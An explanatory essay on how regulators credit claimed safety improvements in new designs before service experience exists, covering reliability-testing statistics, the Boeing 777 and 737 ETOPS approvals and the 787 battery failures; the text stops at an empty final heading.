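# How safety regulators credit claimed improvements in new designs before operating experience exists

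## Why a new design cannot prove its safety record in advance

Safety regulators are public bodies that decide whether aircraft, nuclear reactors, medical devices and other hazardous products may enter use. When a product has been in service for years, they can consult its operating experience, which is its record of failures and failure-free use. A new design has no such record, but its maker may still claim that it is safer than earlier designs. The regulator must then decide how much credit the claim deserves. Credit is the weight a regulator lets a claimed safety feature or improvement carry in a decision, such as whether to waive a requirement or permit a riskier use.

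Suppose a manufacturer has sold one model of household smoke alarm for fifteen years, and fire services know roughly how often it fails to sound in a real fire. The manufacturer now wants to replace it with an alarm that has a new kind of sensor and software to filter out cooking fumes, and says the new alarm will miss fewer fires. The new alarm is a novel design if it differs from approved designs in ways that existing rules or records do not cover. The old alarm can serve as a reference system, which is an existing system whose record or approval supports a claim about a new one. If the manufacturer argues that the new alarm will last as long as the old one because both use the same battery and circuit board, it is making a transfer argument, which uses evidence about one system or environment to support a claim about another. The regulator might grant a conditional approval, which is permission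 with limits on scope, duration or exposure until there is more evidence. For example, it might allow sales to 5,000 homes on condition that each keeps its old alarm for two years.

The manufacturer may write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport. Accidents in those industries between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that complying with design rules made developers examine the safety of their systems thoroughly. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, because the reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. Critics object that a sound safety case is very hard to write or review, and that a weak one therefore gives false assurance. Buhl and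 colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

### How many trials would be enough

The obvious remedy is to test the new alarm until nobody doubts it. Let p be its probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails on a single occasion when it has to act. The alarm passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure probability of p or worse, the regulator chooses n so large that an alarm that bad would get through the whole series only 5% of the time:

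(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is about 3/p. A bound of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure (the approximation gives 3,000), and a bound of 1 in 1,000,000 takes 2,995,731. At one trial a minute, day and night, testing takes about two days for the 1 in 1,000 bound and nearly six years for the 1 in 1,000,000 bound.

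Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) give the same multiples for safety software in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, and note that 99% confidence raises the 3 to 4.6. Doctors use the rule in reverse. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues remind readers that a surgeon who has seen no disaster in n operations should still allow for a true rate as high as 3/n, provided n is above 30. The same arithmetic applies to failure-free miles in an automated vehicle.

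*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) spells out the classical reading of the 95%, in which a system worse than the bound had at most a 5% chance of passing every trial. This does not mean that the alarm now has a 95% chance of being good enough. Anyone who claims that must also state what they believed about the alarm before the test began.

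### What the formula takes for granted

The trials have to represent real use. Burning paper in a laboratory is weak evidence of what will happen with a smouldering mattress. For software, Ladkin and Littlewood require the mix of inputs in future use to be identical, not just similar, to the mix in the record. They give the example of a program with a hidden maintenance mode that no past input has triggered. One input in the new application triggers it, and the program stops doing its job. They also describe developers who assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working. Somebody must also notice every failure, or the count of failure-free trials is meaningless.

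The next assumption is that outcomes are independent, which can be badly wrong. Conditions that make a system fail often occur several times in a row, so successes and failures cluster. In the extreme case of the model Salako and Zhao use, every outcome repeats the one before, so 3,000 successes carry no more information than one. They find that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

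Finally, the system must not change. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, hold that any change to the software restarts the count unless the maker can show why the earlier data still apply. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make things.

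Daniels and Tudor go further and doubt that such statistics suit software at all. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. It starts on 1 March 2016 and runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, which by the rule above puts its failure rate below about one in 11,700 hours. It then fails on 29 February 2020. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that their examples break the conditions for applying this model. He is right about the mathematics, but in practice an assessor could not have learned from four years of failure-free logs that a condition had been broken.

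### The early papers on ultra-high reliability

Two papers from the early 1990s set out the standard argument that testing cannot demonstrate the reliability some industries demand. They were prompted by a civil aviation requirement that catastrophic failure conditions occur less than once in 10^9 hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in thirty years, and an aircraft carries many critical systems.

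In one analysis, an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for t₀ hours without failure should believe that it will survive a further t hours with probability t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance of doubling the clean record is therefore one half. An observer who wants even odds of 10^9 more failure-free hours must first watch the program run without failure for 10^9 hours, or about 114,000 years.

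Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, reached the same conclusion using classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated the expected wait for a single failure when testing a system with a 1 in 10^9 chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The wait is about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

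Finding and fixing faults does not close the gap. The faults that cause failures often are fixed first, and those that remain take longer to appear. Littlewood and Strigini analysed data from a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while its total running time rose nearly twelvefold.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier work and found its basic message still valid, though some details had changed. Faster computers make very long simulated tests feasible, but doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to whatever judges the outputs correct. They also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed numerical limit, such as 1 in 10,000. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence available about it.

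### What can stand in for a record

If testing alone cannot support the claim, the rest of the confidence must come from another source. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must in effect believe the million-hour figure before testing starts.

Tests of the new system itself provide more evidence in some technologies than in others. An engineer who loads a beam to twice its working load learns something about every lighter load, because the beam's behaviour varies smoothly with load. Software, however, fails on particular combinations of inputs, and engineers often can't identify a stress they could increase to test it in the same way.

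Using a related system's record is attractive because the record already exists, but it may be too small a sample, and the new product may not belong to the same population at all. Littlewood and Strigini ask how similar, if at all, software that lands an aircraft automatically is to software that moves its control surfaces. Nobody had a measure of similarity that could answer them. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, consider the argument from an earlier record sound for nominally identical systems in identical environments, and they have worked out a Bayesian treatment for a system that replaces an older one in the same job. Makers can make an old record easier to transfer by changing little at a time, but even small changes can mislead, because reinforcing one part of a structure sometimes shifts the strain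 to another part that was not built to take it.

Engineers who analyze a design try to deduce its reliability from that of its parts. This method is powerful largely because it assumes that the parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of three programs that vote on each output, each wrong once in a million executions. If their errors are independent, two of them will be wrong together about three times in 10^12 executions. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A formal proof, another kind of analysis, applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

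A maker can also point to the process that produced the design. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and the assessor began with no opinion of it, the expected chance of success in the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, so the assessor should still allow about one chance in twelve that the new product falls short, and this assumes that the projects were alike. Civil aviation nonetheless relies on process for software. Daniels and Tudor note that, under its guidance, developing software to a given level does not assign it a failure rate. The British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on digital flight controls, although its head of avionics admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software. His remark appears in *Design for validation*, a paper on building systems that engineers can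 check rigorously.

Limits on early use reduce the harm done while evidence accumulates, though they supply no evidence on the day of approval. According to the survival formula, if the only evidence is 1,000 failure-free hours of testing, a product has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and one chance in 1,001 of surviving the next million. Releasing it widely at once therefore makes at least one failure almost certain, whereas a staged release allows lessons from each stage to inform the next. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini accept that regulators may set less stringent requirements early in a system's life, provided they present this as a decision about acceptable risk and do not overstate the technical evidence to justify it.

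Combining several of these kinds of evidence helps less than one might hope. According to the 1993 analysis, a good process record followed by a long test without failures gives an assessor more confidence than either would alone, but not dramatically more.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can credit a false improvement, and people then use a product more dangerous than they were told. It can also refuse credit to a real improvement, which keeps the older, less safe design in use. Statisticians call these the consumer's risk and the producer's risk, and Butler and Finelli use the terms for accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one. "Producer's risk" is a little misleading in matters of safety, because people who keep using the older design also lose.

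The failure-free test limits the chance of approving a design that is no safer than the old one, but not the chance of rejecting one that is safer. Suppose the old smoke alarm misses one fire in 1,000 and the regulator requires the new one to detect 2,995 test fires without a miss. An alarm that misses one fire in 2,000 has only about a 22% chance of passing, and one that misses one in 10,000 still fails the test about one time in four. If the regulator allowed one miss and lengthened the series to about 4,740 trials, an alarm no better than the old one would still have a 5% chance of passing, while the chance for the twice-as-good alarm would rise to about 31%. Raising that chance much further would take many more trials.

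The harm done by demanding too much proof of a new design depends on what the design would replace. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, then only a proposal. Human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk, so insisting on the level of proof required for aircraft would keep patients with the more dangerous option. Where the existing arrangement is already very safe, they advise scepticism towards a replacement that would itself need ultra-high reliability. Even "no worse than before" can be hard to define. A new fire alarm may miss fewer fires but give more false alarms, and whether it makes a household safer then depends on whether people respond by removing the battery.

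One answer is to cap the credit a design can receive. Littlewood and Strigini report that, under guidelines for the British nuclear industry at the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower failure rate had to rely on separate safety mechanisms to achieve it. The cap guards against giving too much credit but sometimes gives too little. A program that failed only once in a million demands would have earned no more credit than one that failed once in 10,000.

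## The Boeing 777: approval for long flights over water without a service record

American aviation rules long put a similar limit on the credit a twin-engine airliner could earn. However reliable its engines were, it could not fly a route with any point more than an hour from an adequate airport unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, granted an exception. Airlines calculate the hour at the aircraft's one-engine cruising speed in still air.

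The restriction made sense for piston engines. *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013), a legal history of the rule, reports that in 1952 these engines failed about once every 4,000 flight hours. Double failures happened about once every 8 million hours, so a fleet of 200 aircraft, each flying 2,500 hours a year, would have one every sixteen years on average. Jet engines became far more reliable, and the industry pressed for exceptions.

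The FAA granted the first exception in 1977, for flights up to 75 minutes from an airport over the Caribbean (FAA, 2007). It issued guidance for flights up to 120 minutes away in 1985 and extended the limit to 180 minutes in 1988, which allowed twin-engine aircraft to cross most of the world's oceans. Flying under these exceptions became known as ETOPS, then short for extended-range operation with two-engine airplanes.

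### Earning an exception through service

The 1988 guidance gave credit for operating experience in two steps. An aircraft with a particular type of engine normally qualified for 120 minutes after its worldwide fleet had accumulated at least 250,000 engine-hours, and for 180 minutes after another year of reliable flying at 120 minutes. A twin-engine aircraft accumulates two engine-hours for each hour it flies. The FAA could accept fewer hours if the applicant had other evidence to make up for the shortfall.

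The main measure was the inflight shutdown rate, the number of engine shutdowns in flight per 1,000 engine-hours over the previous twelve months. The FAA looked for a rate of about 0.05 or less for 120-minute approval and 0.02 or less for 180-minute approval. It also examined the cause of each shutdown and listed the corrections airlines had to make before flying ETOPS routes.

A rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours is one shutdown in 50,000 engine-hours. If one engine stops three hours from the nearest airport, the chance that the other stops on the way there is 3 in 50,000, or about 1 in 17,000. This assumes that the engines fail independently, which may not hold if a mechanic makes the same mistake on both. The FAA's guidance included special procedures for such dual maintenance.

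Boeing applied in June 1990 to certify the 777, a long-range twin-engine airliner with more than 300 seats in a typical layout. It asked the FAA to approve the aircraft for extended-range twin-engine operations (ETOPS) on the same day as the basic design. Under the existing guidance, airlines would have had to keep the 777 closer to airports for well over a year before flying it on routes up to 180 minutes from an airport.

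### Special conditions in place of a record

No procedure existed for such an approval, so the FAA used special conditions, which are requirements it writes for a single aircraft model when its general rules do not adequately cover a novel or unusual feature. It publishes a draft, answers comments and adds the final text to the model's other requirements. The conditions must make the aircraft as safe as the general rules would make a conventional one. For the 777, the unusual feature was the idea of finding an aircraft suitable for ETOPS at certification, rather than a piece of equipment.

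The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) contained five elements that the agency considered sufficient together, but not individually, to make up for the missing service record. The first, design for reliability, required Boeing to design the engines and their supporting systems to prevent faults that could cause an inflight shutdown. The general rules had required only that an aircraft could fly on and land safely after a shutdown, so preventing shutdowns had not been a major design objective. Engineers now had to consider in ordinary design decisions whether a fault might stop an engine.

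Boeing also had to review the design, manufacturing and operating problems of its earlier aircraft and state what it had done to keep each from recurring on the 777. The review covered suppliers' equipment and, where possible, components on other makers' aircraft. This is a modest transfer argument, because it uses the older aircraft to identify causes of failure, not as evidence that the 777 would have the same low failure rate. The FAA expected that removing the known causes would leave some margin for unforeseen ones.

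Testing was the most visible element. One engine of each type offered, in its complete housing, had to run for 3,000 cycles on the ground, each representing a flight. For each engine type, an aircraft also had to make at least 1,000 flights simulating airline service, with crews and mechanics following the manuals that airlines would use. At least 500 of those flights had to use the engine from the ground test or another heavily used one, because a test stand could not reproduce conditions at altitude. Boeing had to separately test any technology that was new to the company.

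Under the fourth element, demonstrated reliability, failures during flight testing had to be of the same kinds, and about as frequent, as those on the reference systems, which were aircraft already approved for 180-minute diversions. A board drawn from several FAA offices made the comparison, relying partly on engineering judgment. If a problem required a major redesign, the agency could delay approval or allow a shorter diversion time.

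Finally, the special conditions required Boeing to track problems, report any that could affect ETOPS safety, and show that its corrections worked before the FAA would approve the aircraft. The tracking had to continue for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours of airline service. Over the same period, one engine of each type had to keep running on test, ahead of the most heavily used engine in the fleet, so that wear would show up there first. The older guidance had required 250,000 engine-hours of service before approval.

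Even after regulators approved the design, each airline had to show that it could maintain and operate the aircraft to the necessary standard before it could fly ETOPS routes.

### Why 3,000 cycles

The FAA based the length of the engine test on the history of aircraft it had assessed under the older guidance. On those aircraft, 99% of the problems that led to inflight shutdowns had occurred within 3,000 cycles. The FAA concluded that the planned tests would reveal "virtually all potential causes of inflight shutdowns".

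The 99% figure alone does not establish that, because it describes whole fleets, in which many engines went through their first 3,000 cycles, whereas the ground test used one engine of each type. Suppose a fault stops one engine in fifty before it reaches 3,000 cycles. A large fleet will soon reveal the fault, but a single test engine has only a 2% chance of doing so. The test is much more likely to reveal faults that every engine shares.

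The FAA argued that most of the important faults were of this shared kind. When components had been less reliable than predicted, the cause was usually a basic design or manufacturing deficiency that more extensive testing could have detected, and random failures contributed little.

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003), a proposed revision for newer versions of the 777, gives a lower percentage. According to the Boeing data it cites, which date from the time of the original conditions, 95% of new significant failure modes occurred within 3,000 cycles. The two percentages may measure different things, since a significant failure mode does not always lead to a shutdown.

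### Objections to approval without service

Seven parties commented on the draft conditions, and two of them opposed 180-minute approval without any airline service. One of the two proposed that the FAA allow 120 minutes at certification, and 180 only after 20,000 engine-hours for engines derived from earlier models or 50,000 for engines with new technology. The FAA replied that it had already taken the limits of each element into account.

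Another commenter accepted the idea but challenged the evidence behind it. The FAA had said that several recent aircraft with new or heavily modified engines were reliable enough for ETOPS from the day they entered service. The commenter said that no completely new combination of aircraft and engine had achieved this, only products very similar to earlier designs.

The FAA answered the commenter with the example of the Airbus A320, the only all-new twin certified since 1985 that was then flying ETOPS routes. Four months after the A320 entered service, its shutdown rate was 0.14, seven times the limit for 180 minutes, and the rate did not fall to 0.02 until the sixteenth month. But the early rate was high because the fleet had flown so little, and crews had shut down only two engines in flight in the first two years. The FAA took this as clear evidence that the A320 had met the standard from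 the start.

The evidence is weaker than that, because two shutdowns are too few to show whether the A320's poor start was bad luck or a real weakness that engineers then corrected. If a single shutdown produced the rate of 0.14, the fleet had accumulated only about 7,000 engine-hours at the time. An engine that exactly met the 0.02 limit would have a 13% chance of at least one shutdown in that many hours.

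The agency also refused to treat derivative engines more leniently than new ones. It pointed out that the industry had never agreed on how to tell them apart, and that every turbine engine since the first was in some sense a derivative. It was more willing to give credit for similarity between versions of the 777. When manufacturers later offered more powerful versions of the three original engines, the FAA accepted the original 3,000-cycle and 1,000-cycle tests for them, along with smaller tests of whatever had changed.

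Lessons from earlier aircraft are hardest to apply when the technology is new. One commenter noted that a manufacturer then has no previous experience to learn from, and asked how much airline service a completely new design would need. The FAA agreed that past experience may lose relevance as designs diverge, but declined to say how much service would be needed. It argued that general lessons still apply, such as designing connectors so that mechanics cannot cross them, and that the required tests of new technology would provide further evidence. Such tests cover only the failures that somebody thinks to test for, which later became important with the lithium-ion batteries of Boeing's 787.

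### What the tests could show statistically

A commenter also objected that the reliability ETOPS requires is too high for a test program to demonstrate directly with enough confidence. The FAA agreed, saying the tests would not give a statistically significant sample for calculating a failure rate, so it left the numerical shutdown limit out of the special conditions.

The shortfall is large. By the 3/p rule, showing with 95% confidence that an engine's shutdown rate is no higher than 0.02 per 1,000 hours takes

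3 / 0.00002 = 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown.

If the 1,000 test flights averaged two hours, the aircraft's two engines ran for a combined 4,000 hours. The actual total was probably lower, because the FAA later reported that only 91 of the flights had lasted two hours or more. An engine type with ten times the permitted shutdown rate would have about a 45% chance of running for 4,000 hours without a shutdown.

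The objectors' proposal would not have provided enough evidence to establish a shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours. Even with no shutdowns, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be 0.06 after 50,000 hours and 0.15 after 20,000. The older guidance also asked for a good observed rate, not statistical proof. A fleet with five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours has an observed rate of 0.02, but the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 0.042. To bring that bound down to 0.02, the fleet could have had at most one shutdown. Still, the FAA was giving up 250,000 hours of experience with real airlines, a far larger and more realistic sample than any test program.

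In place of a service record, the FAA relied on a pattern from earlier programs: aircraft with more basic design problems during certification testing generally had more problems in service. The agency gave no figures for this correlation. It used the pattern to judge whether the 777's design was mature, and did not claim to have measured the aircraft's reliability.

### The 777 in service

The FAA approved the first 777, with Pratt & Whitney engines, for ETOPS on 30 May 1995, and the aircraft entered service the following month. Approval with the other two engine types came in October 1996. None of the three engine types had an inflight shutdown in at least its first year of service. The FAA later published their peak shutdown rates and a list of notable engine problems between October 1995 and November 1998.

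| Engine type | Highest 12-month shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Events labelled as inflight shutdowns in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Pratt & Whitney PW4000 | 0.018 (October 1996) | 2 |
| General Electric GE90 | 0.021 (July 1998) | 5 |
| Rolls-Royce Trent | 0.016 (December 1997) | 1 |

The agency wrote that the rates stayed within the 0.02 limit, although by its own figures the GE90's rate was slightly above it for one month.

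The rates do not show how many problems came close to causing a shutdown. The list has 24 entries, including a sheared oil pump drive shaft, a cracked gearbox housing and several serious oil leaks. The FAA acknowledged that the rates would have been significantly higher if all these events had ended in shutdowns. During the first two years after each approval, the FAA worried that the process had missed faults it should have caught. It credited Boeing, the engine makers and the regulators with working together to prevent repeats.

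At least four of the eight shutdowns followed mistakes in installation or maintenance. In August 1996, for instance, a crew shut down an engine because somebody had left a plastic shipping cap in an oil line during a fleet upgrade. Testing a design is of limited use for finding such mistakes, even when mechanics follow the airline manuals during the test.

The ground tests, however, had produced warnings that nobody followed up. When the manufacturers took the engines apart after the 3,000-cycle tests, they noted some parts in unusual condition but classed these as minor deviations. The FAA did not require the manufacturers to investigate how the parts might deteriorate in service. Parts in the same condition later led to shutdowns and diversions. The FAA concluded that a more thorough inspection and analysis could have revealed most of the early engine failure modes. In 1994 it had assured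 a commenter that its board would need a complete teardown of each test engine, but the conditions for approval did not include this requirement, so each manufacturer had inspected its engines to its own standard.

ETOPS also has to protect an aircraft after an engine stops. In March 2003 the crew of a United Airlines 777 flying from Auckland to Los Angeles shut down an engine over the Pacific after a bearing failed. DeSantis recounts that they flew on the other engine for 177 minutes and landed safely in Hawaii.

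DeSantis judged in 2013 that no ETOPS flight had been lost to a danger ETOPS was meant to address. In 2008, a British Airways 777 had come down just short of a London runway, without loss of life, after ice clogged a heat exchanger in its fuel system. DeSantis did not count this accident, on the grounds that landing is not part of the ETOPS portion of a flight. Excluding it is debatable, because the FAA wanted its revised tests to cover hazards including water that freezes during a long cruise.

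### The 737 that passed its tests

In 1994 Boeing asked for similar early approval of the 737 Next Generation, an updated version of an aircraft with an excellent service record, but wanted to skip some of the tests done for the 777. The FAA did not accept Boeing's proposed changes to the aircraft test and never issued special conditions for the 737. It did accept that Boeing's other work, including a 3,000-cycle engine test, justified reducing the service requirement to 15,000 engine-hours.

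The testing revealed no significant design problems in the engines, and the fleet passed 15,000 hours in April 1998 without an inflight shutdown. The first shutdown occurred on 9 May, at about 30,000 hours, while the FAA was still assessing the aircraft. Five more followed by the end of July. The shutdown rate peaked at 0.085, above the 0.05 limit for 120-minute approval. The six shutdowns had three causes, and the fleet was accumulating hours so quickly that new incidents occurred before engineers could correct the known faults. The FAA approved the aircraft for 120 minutes about a year after it entered service, when the fleet had more than 300,000 engine-hours and the rate had fallen to 0.020.

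The first 15,000 hours without a shutdown were weak evidence of a low shutdown rate, because an engine with a true rate of 0.085 per 1,000 hours has about a 28% chance of running that long without one.

The episode also bears on the dispute over new and derivative designs, because the derivative 737 had a worse start than the new 777. In these two cases, resemblance to a proven aircraft was a poor guide to early performance. The FAA concluded more broadly that the absence of significant failures in testing does not show that an aircraft is ready, although such failures can show that it is not.

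By 2003 the FAA was describing the design and test requirements more cautiously. It said they did not ensure that a new aircraft would be as reliable as one with a service record, but they provided an acceptable starting point, and problem tracking would then keep the fleet safe. The FAA still considered the five elements together an adequate substitute for service experience, although much of the credit now depended on what people would do after approval.

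This works best while the fleet is small. The FAA suggested that a manufacturer whose new aircraft was entering service in large numbers might find it cheaper to wait for service experience than to meet the early-approval requirements. The FAA's reason was cost, but a fast-growing fleet also exposes more passengers to a fault before engineers can correct it.

### Three routes in the later rule

The 2003 proposal changed both main tests. Manufacturers would have to take the engine apart completely after the 3,000-cycle ground test and analyze anything abnormal. They would also replace the 1,000 simulated airline flights with a program focused on long flights and diversions. Engine shutdowns are most common during takeoff, at 6 to 16 times the average rate, and the FAA thought the ground test covered those well enough if a proper inspection followed. Shutdowns during cruise are rarer but matter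 most when an aircraft is far from an airport, and the original test flights had mostly been short.

Both changes appear in Appendix K to Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations, which the FAA adopted in 2007. The appendix turned special conditions for one model into a general rule. Its text, in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, gives the maker of a twin-engine aircraft three routes to approval.

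| Route | Airline service before approval | Evidence about engine shutdowns | Flight test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service experience | 250,000 engine-hours, or fewer if the FAA accepts compensating factors | Observed rate of 0.05 or less for 120 minutes, 0.02 for 180 and 0.01 beyond that, unless the FAA approves otherwise | Diversion on one engine with the worst system failures likely in service |
| Early ETOPS | None | Design to prevent shutdowns (analysis aims at 0.02 or less up to 180 minutes, 0.01 beyond), plus engine test and disassembly | Full program of long flights and maximum-length diversions, with exposure to humid and bad weather |
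| Combined | At least 15,000 engine-hours | As for Early ETOPS | As for service experience |

The 1994 conditions left out shutdown limits, which later returned for new designs as an objective for engineers to meet by analysis. Only aircraft that already have a service record must meet the limits in observed performance.

The combined route requires 15,000 engine-hours of service, the same number that the 737 had completed just before its run of shutdowns. Even with no shutdowns, that record supports an upper bound of only 0.2 per 1,000 hours, ten times the limit for 180-minute approval. But the service replaces only the full flight program, which the FAA says amounts to a few hundred hours, so it provides far more exposure than the program would. Airline service does not include deliberate failures far from an airport, so the applicant must still fly a diversion test.

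The draft rule would have let applicants go below 15,000 hours if they showed equivalent safety by other means. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, feared that applicants could use this provision to bypass the requirements altogether. The FAA removed the provision but noted that its general rules already allowed it to accept equivalent safety.

The Joint Aviation Authorities, which then coordinated European aviation regulation, and the British Civil Aviation Authority made the opposite objection, that the rule was too prescriptive. They wanted the FAA to agree on validation methods with each applicant. The FAA answered that two manufacturers had nearly all the experience with ETOPS approval, and that newcomers needed a consistent standard based on methods that had worked. An applicant could still propose an alternative under the general rules.

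The same two bodies worried that an aircraft approved early might break the fleet-wide shutdown limit almost at once, because chance strongly affects the rate of a small fleet. The FAA gave the example of ten twin-engine aircraft that each fly ten hours a day and together accumulate 73,000 engine-hours in a year. One shutdown puts their rate at 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the limit of 0.01 for flights beyond 180 minutes, and keeps it there for twelve months. For an aircraft approved without a service record, the manufacturer's duty to help keep the worldwide rate within the limit therefore begins only after the fleet has accumulated 250,000 engine-hours.

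## The Boeing 787 battery: a failure estimate that service contradicted

In 2007, the FAA had to decide what to require of large lithium-ion batteries, which airliners had hardly used. Boeing wanted two on its new 787. One would start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that generates electricity. The other, the main battery, would power selected equipment in normal operation and after failures. Both were the same 28-kilogram model, with eight cells containing a flammable liquid.

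The FAA added requirements for nickel-cadmium batteries in 1977 and 1978, after the batteries had become common in small aircraft and fires and failures had increased. For the 787's battery, it set requirements before the aircraft flew, using special conditions as it had for the 777.

In its 2007 notice, the FAA acknowledged that commercial aviation had little experience with rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. It cited problems that telephone makers and the electric vehicle industry had noticed. The cells could ignite when overcharged, permanently lose capacity when discharged too far, and leak flammable liquid. They were also much more prone than older types to thermal runaway, in which heat inside a cell sets off reactions that produce more heat.

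The FAA wrote nine conditions, which fall into four groups.

| Conditions | Requirement | What the FAA wanted to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 7 | Keep cells at safe temperatures and pressures, rule out self-sustaining rises in either, and control charging automatically, with a cut-off if the battery overheats or fails | Thermal runaway, fire and explosion |
| 3, 4 and 5 | Keep escaping gases below hazardous quantities, meet the fire rule for flammable fluids, and protect structure and wiring from corrosive fluids | Harm from whatever a failed cell releases |
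| 6 | Protect structure and essential systems from the most heat that a short circuit in the battery or a single cell can generate | Heat damage outside the battery |
| 8 and 9 | Warn the crew when charge is low, check capacity regularly, and store spare batteries properly | A battery without enough power when the aircraft needs it |

The Air Line Pilots Association wanted the FAA to require a means for the crew to put out a battery fire. The FAA replied that the conditions were meant to prevent such fires, and issued them unchanged.

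The conditions covered the problems that later occurred. Condition 2 required a design that ruled out thermal runaway, and condition 6 dealt with the heat from a short circuit in a single cell. The FAA still had to judge whether Boeing's evidence showed that the battery met these conditions.

### The evidence before service

That evidence appears in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

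In its safety assessment of September 2009, Boeing classed the release of smoke and fire from a battery as catastrophic, which meant that it had to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Boeing classed venting without fire, in which a cell bursts its relief disc and releases smoke or fluid, as hazardous, with a limit of once in 10 million flight hours.

Boeing concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, and added protections to make overcharging a one-in-a-billion event. It expected that an internal short circuit, an unintended electrical contact inside a cell, would make only that cell vent, and that the aircraft's ventilation would clear the smoke.

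Boeing relied on the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa of Japan, for the rate of venting. The 787 cells had no service record, so GS Yuasa used about 14,000 of its large industrial cells as a reference system. None of them had failed. Boeing used this record to estimate the rate of cell venting at about one in 10 million flight hours.

The sample may well have been large enough. By the 3/p rule, showing with 95% confidence that an eight-cell battery vents no more than once in 10 million hours requires 240 million cell-hours without a failure. The 14,000 cells would reach that total in about two years of continuous use. But the calculation applies only to industrial cells in industrial use.

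GS Yuasa argued that the record would transfer because a cell's failure rate depended more on its mechanical design and manufacture, which were similar in both kinds of cell, than on its materials. In its view, some differences in chemistry might change the effects of a failure but not its probability. It also judged that the two kinds of cell would have similar operating conditions, but the NTSB found no documented analysis comparing their workloads and environments. Changes in altitude, for example, would stress only the aircraft cells.

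Development batteries for the 787 had already failed twice. In November 2006 one caught fire while engineers were charging it for a test, and in July 2009 a cell vented during a test of the whole electrical system. Investigators suspected an internal short circuit in both cases. The companies changed the design each time, mainly to prevent dangerous charging. Neither failure happened in normal use, so neither should have counted as a service failure, but both were a reason to look harder at internal short circuits.

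The belief that one cell's failure would not spread rested mainly on a test GS Yuasa ran in November 2006. Engineers drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged battery to cause a short circuit. The cell heated up and released smoke. The cells beside it warmed but did not vent. The companies told the NTSB that they had run other nail tests but could not produce records of them.

### Two failures in nine days

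On 7 January 2013, cleaners at Boston's airport found smoke in the cabin of a parked Japan Airlines 787 whose passengers had just left. The aircraft had flown only 169 hours. A mechanic found two small flames at the battery for the auxiliary power unit. One cell had gone into thermal runaway, and the failure had spread to the others.

The ventilation did not clear the smoke, although Boeing had expected it to. The auxiliary power unit shut down when its battery failed, and nothing else was then supplying electricity to the valves that direct smoke out of the aircraft.

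On 16 January the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 that had climbed above 32,000 feet on a domestic flight in Japan. The crew landed at Takamatsu, where four passengers suffered minor injuries on the escape slides. The two Japanese airlines stopped flying the 787. The FAA grounded American 787s the same day, and other regulators followed. According to DeSantis, no airliner model had been grounded since the DC-10 in 1979.

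By then 50 aircraft had flown 51,662 hours in service, or about 52,000. If Boeing's estimate was right, the expected number of ventings was

52,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0052.

If ventings occur independently, the chance of two or more is

1 − e^(−0.0052) × (1 + 0.0052) ≈ 0.0000135, or about 1 in 74,000.

Boeing may have meant the estimate to apply to each of an aircraft's two batteries. That doubles the expected number of failures and raises the chance of two failures to about 1 in 19,000. The failures may also have had a common cause, such as cold weather. Both aircraft operated from Tokyo, which had colder winters than any other 787 base. Even if the two failures count as a single event, the chance of at least one such event was only about 1 in 190.

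The observed rate was one venting in about 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times Boeing's estimate. Two events give only a rough measure of the rate, but even the lower 95% confidence bound, about one venting in 145,000 hours, is about 70 times Boeing's estimate.

### Where the evidence went wrong

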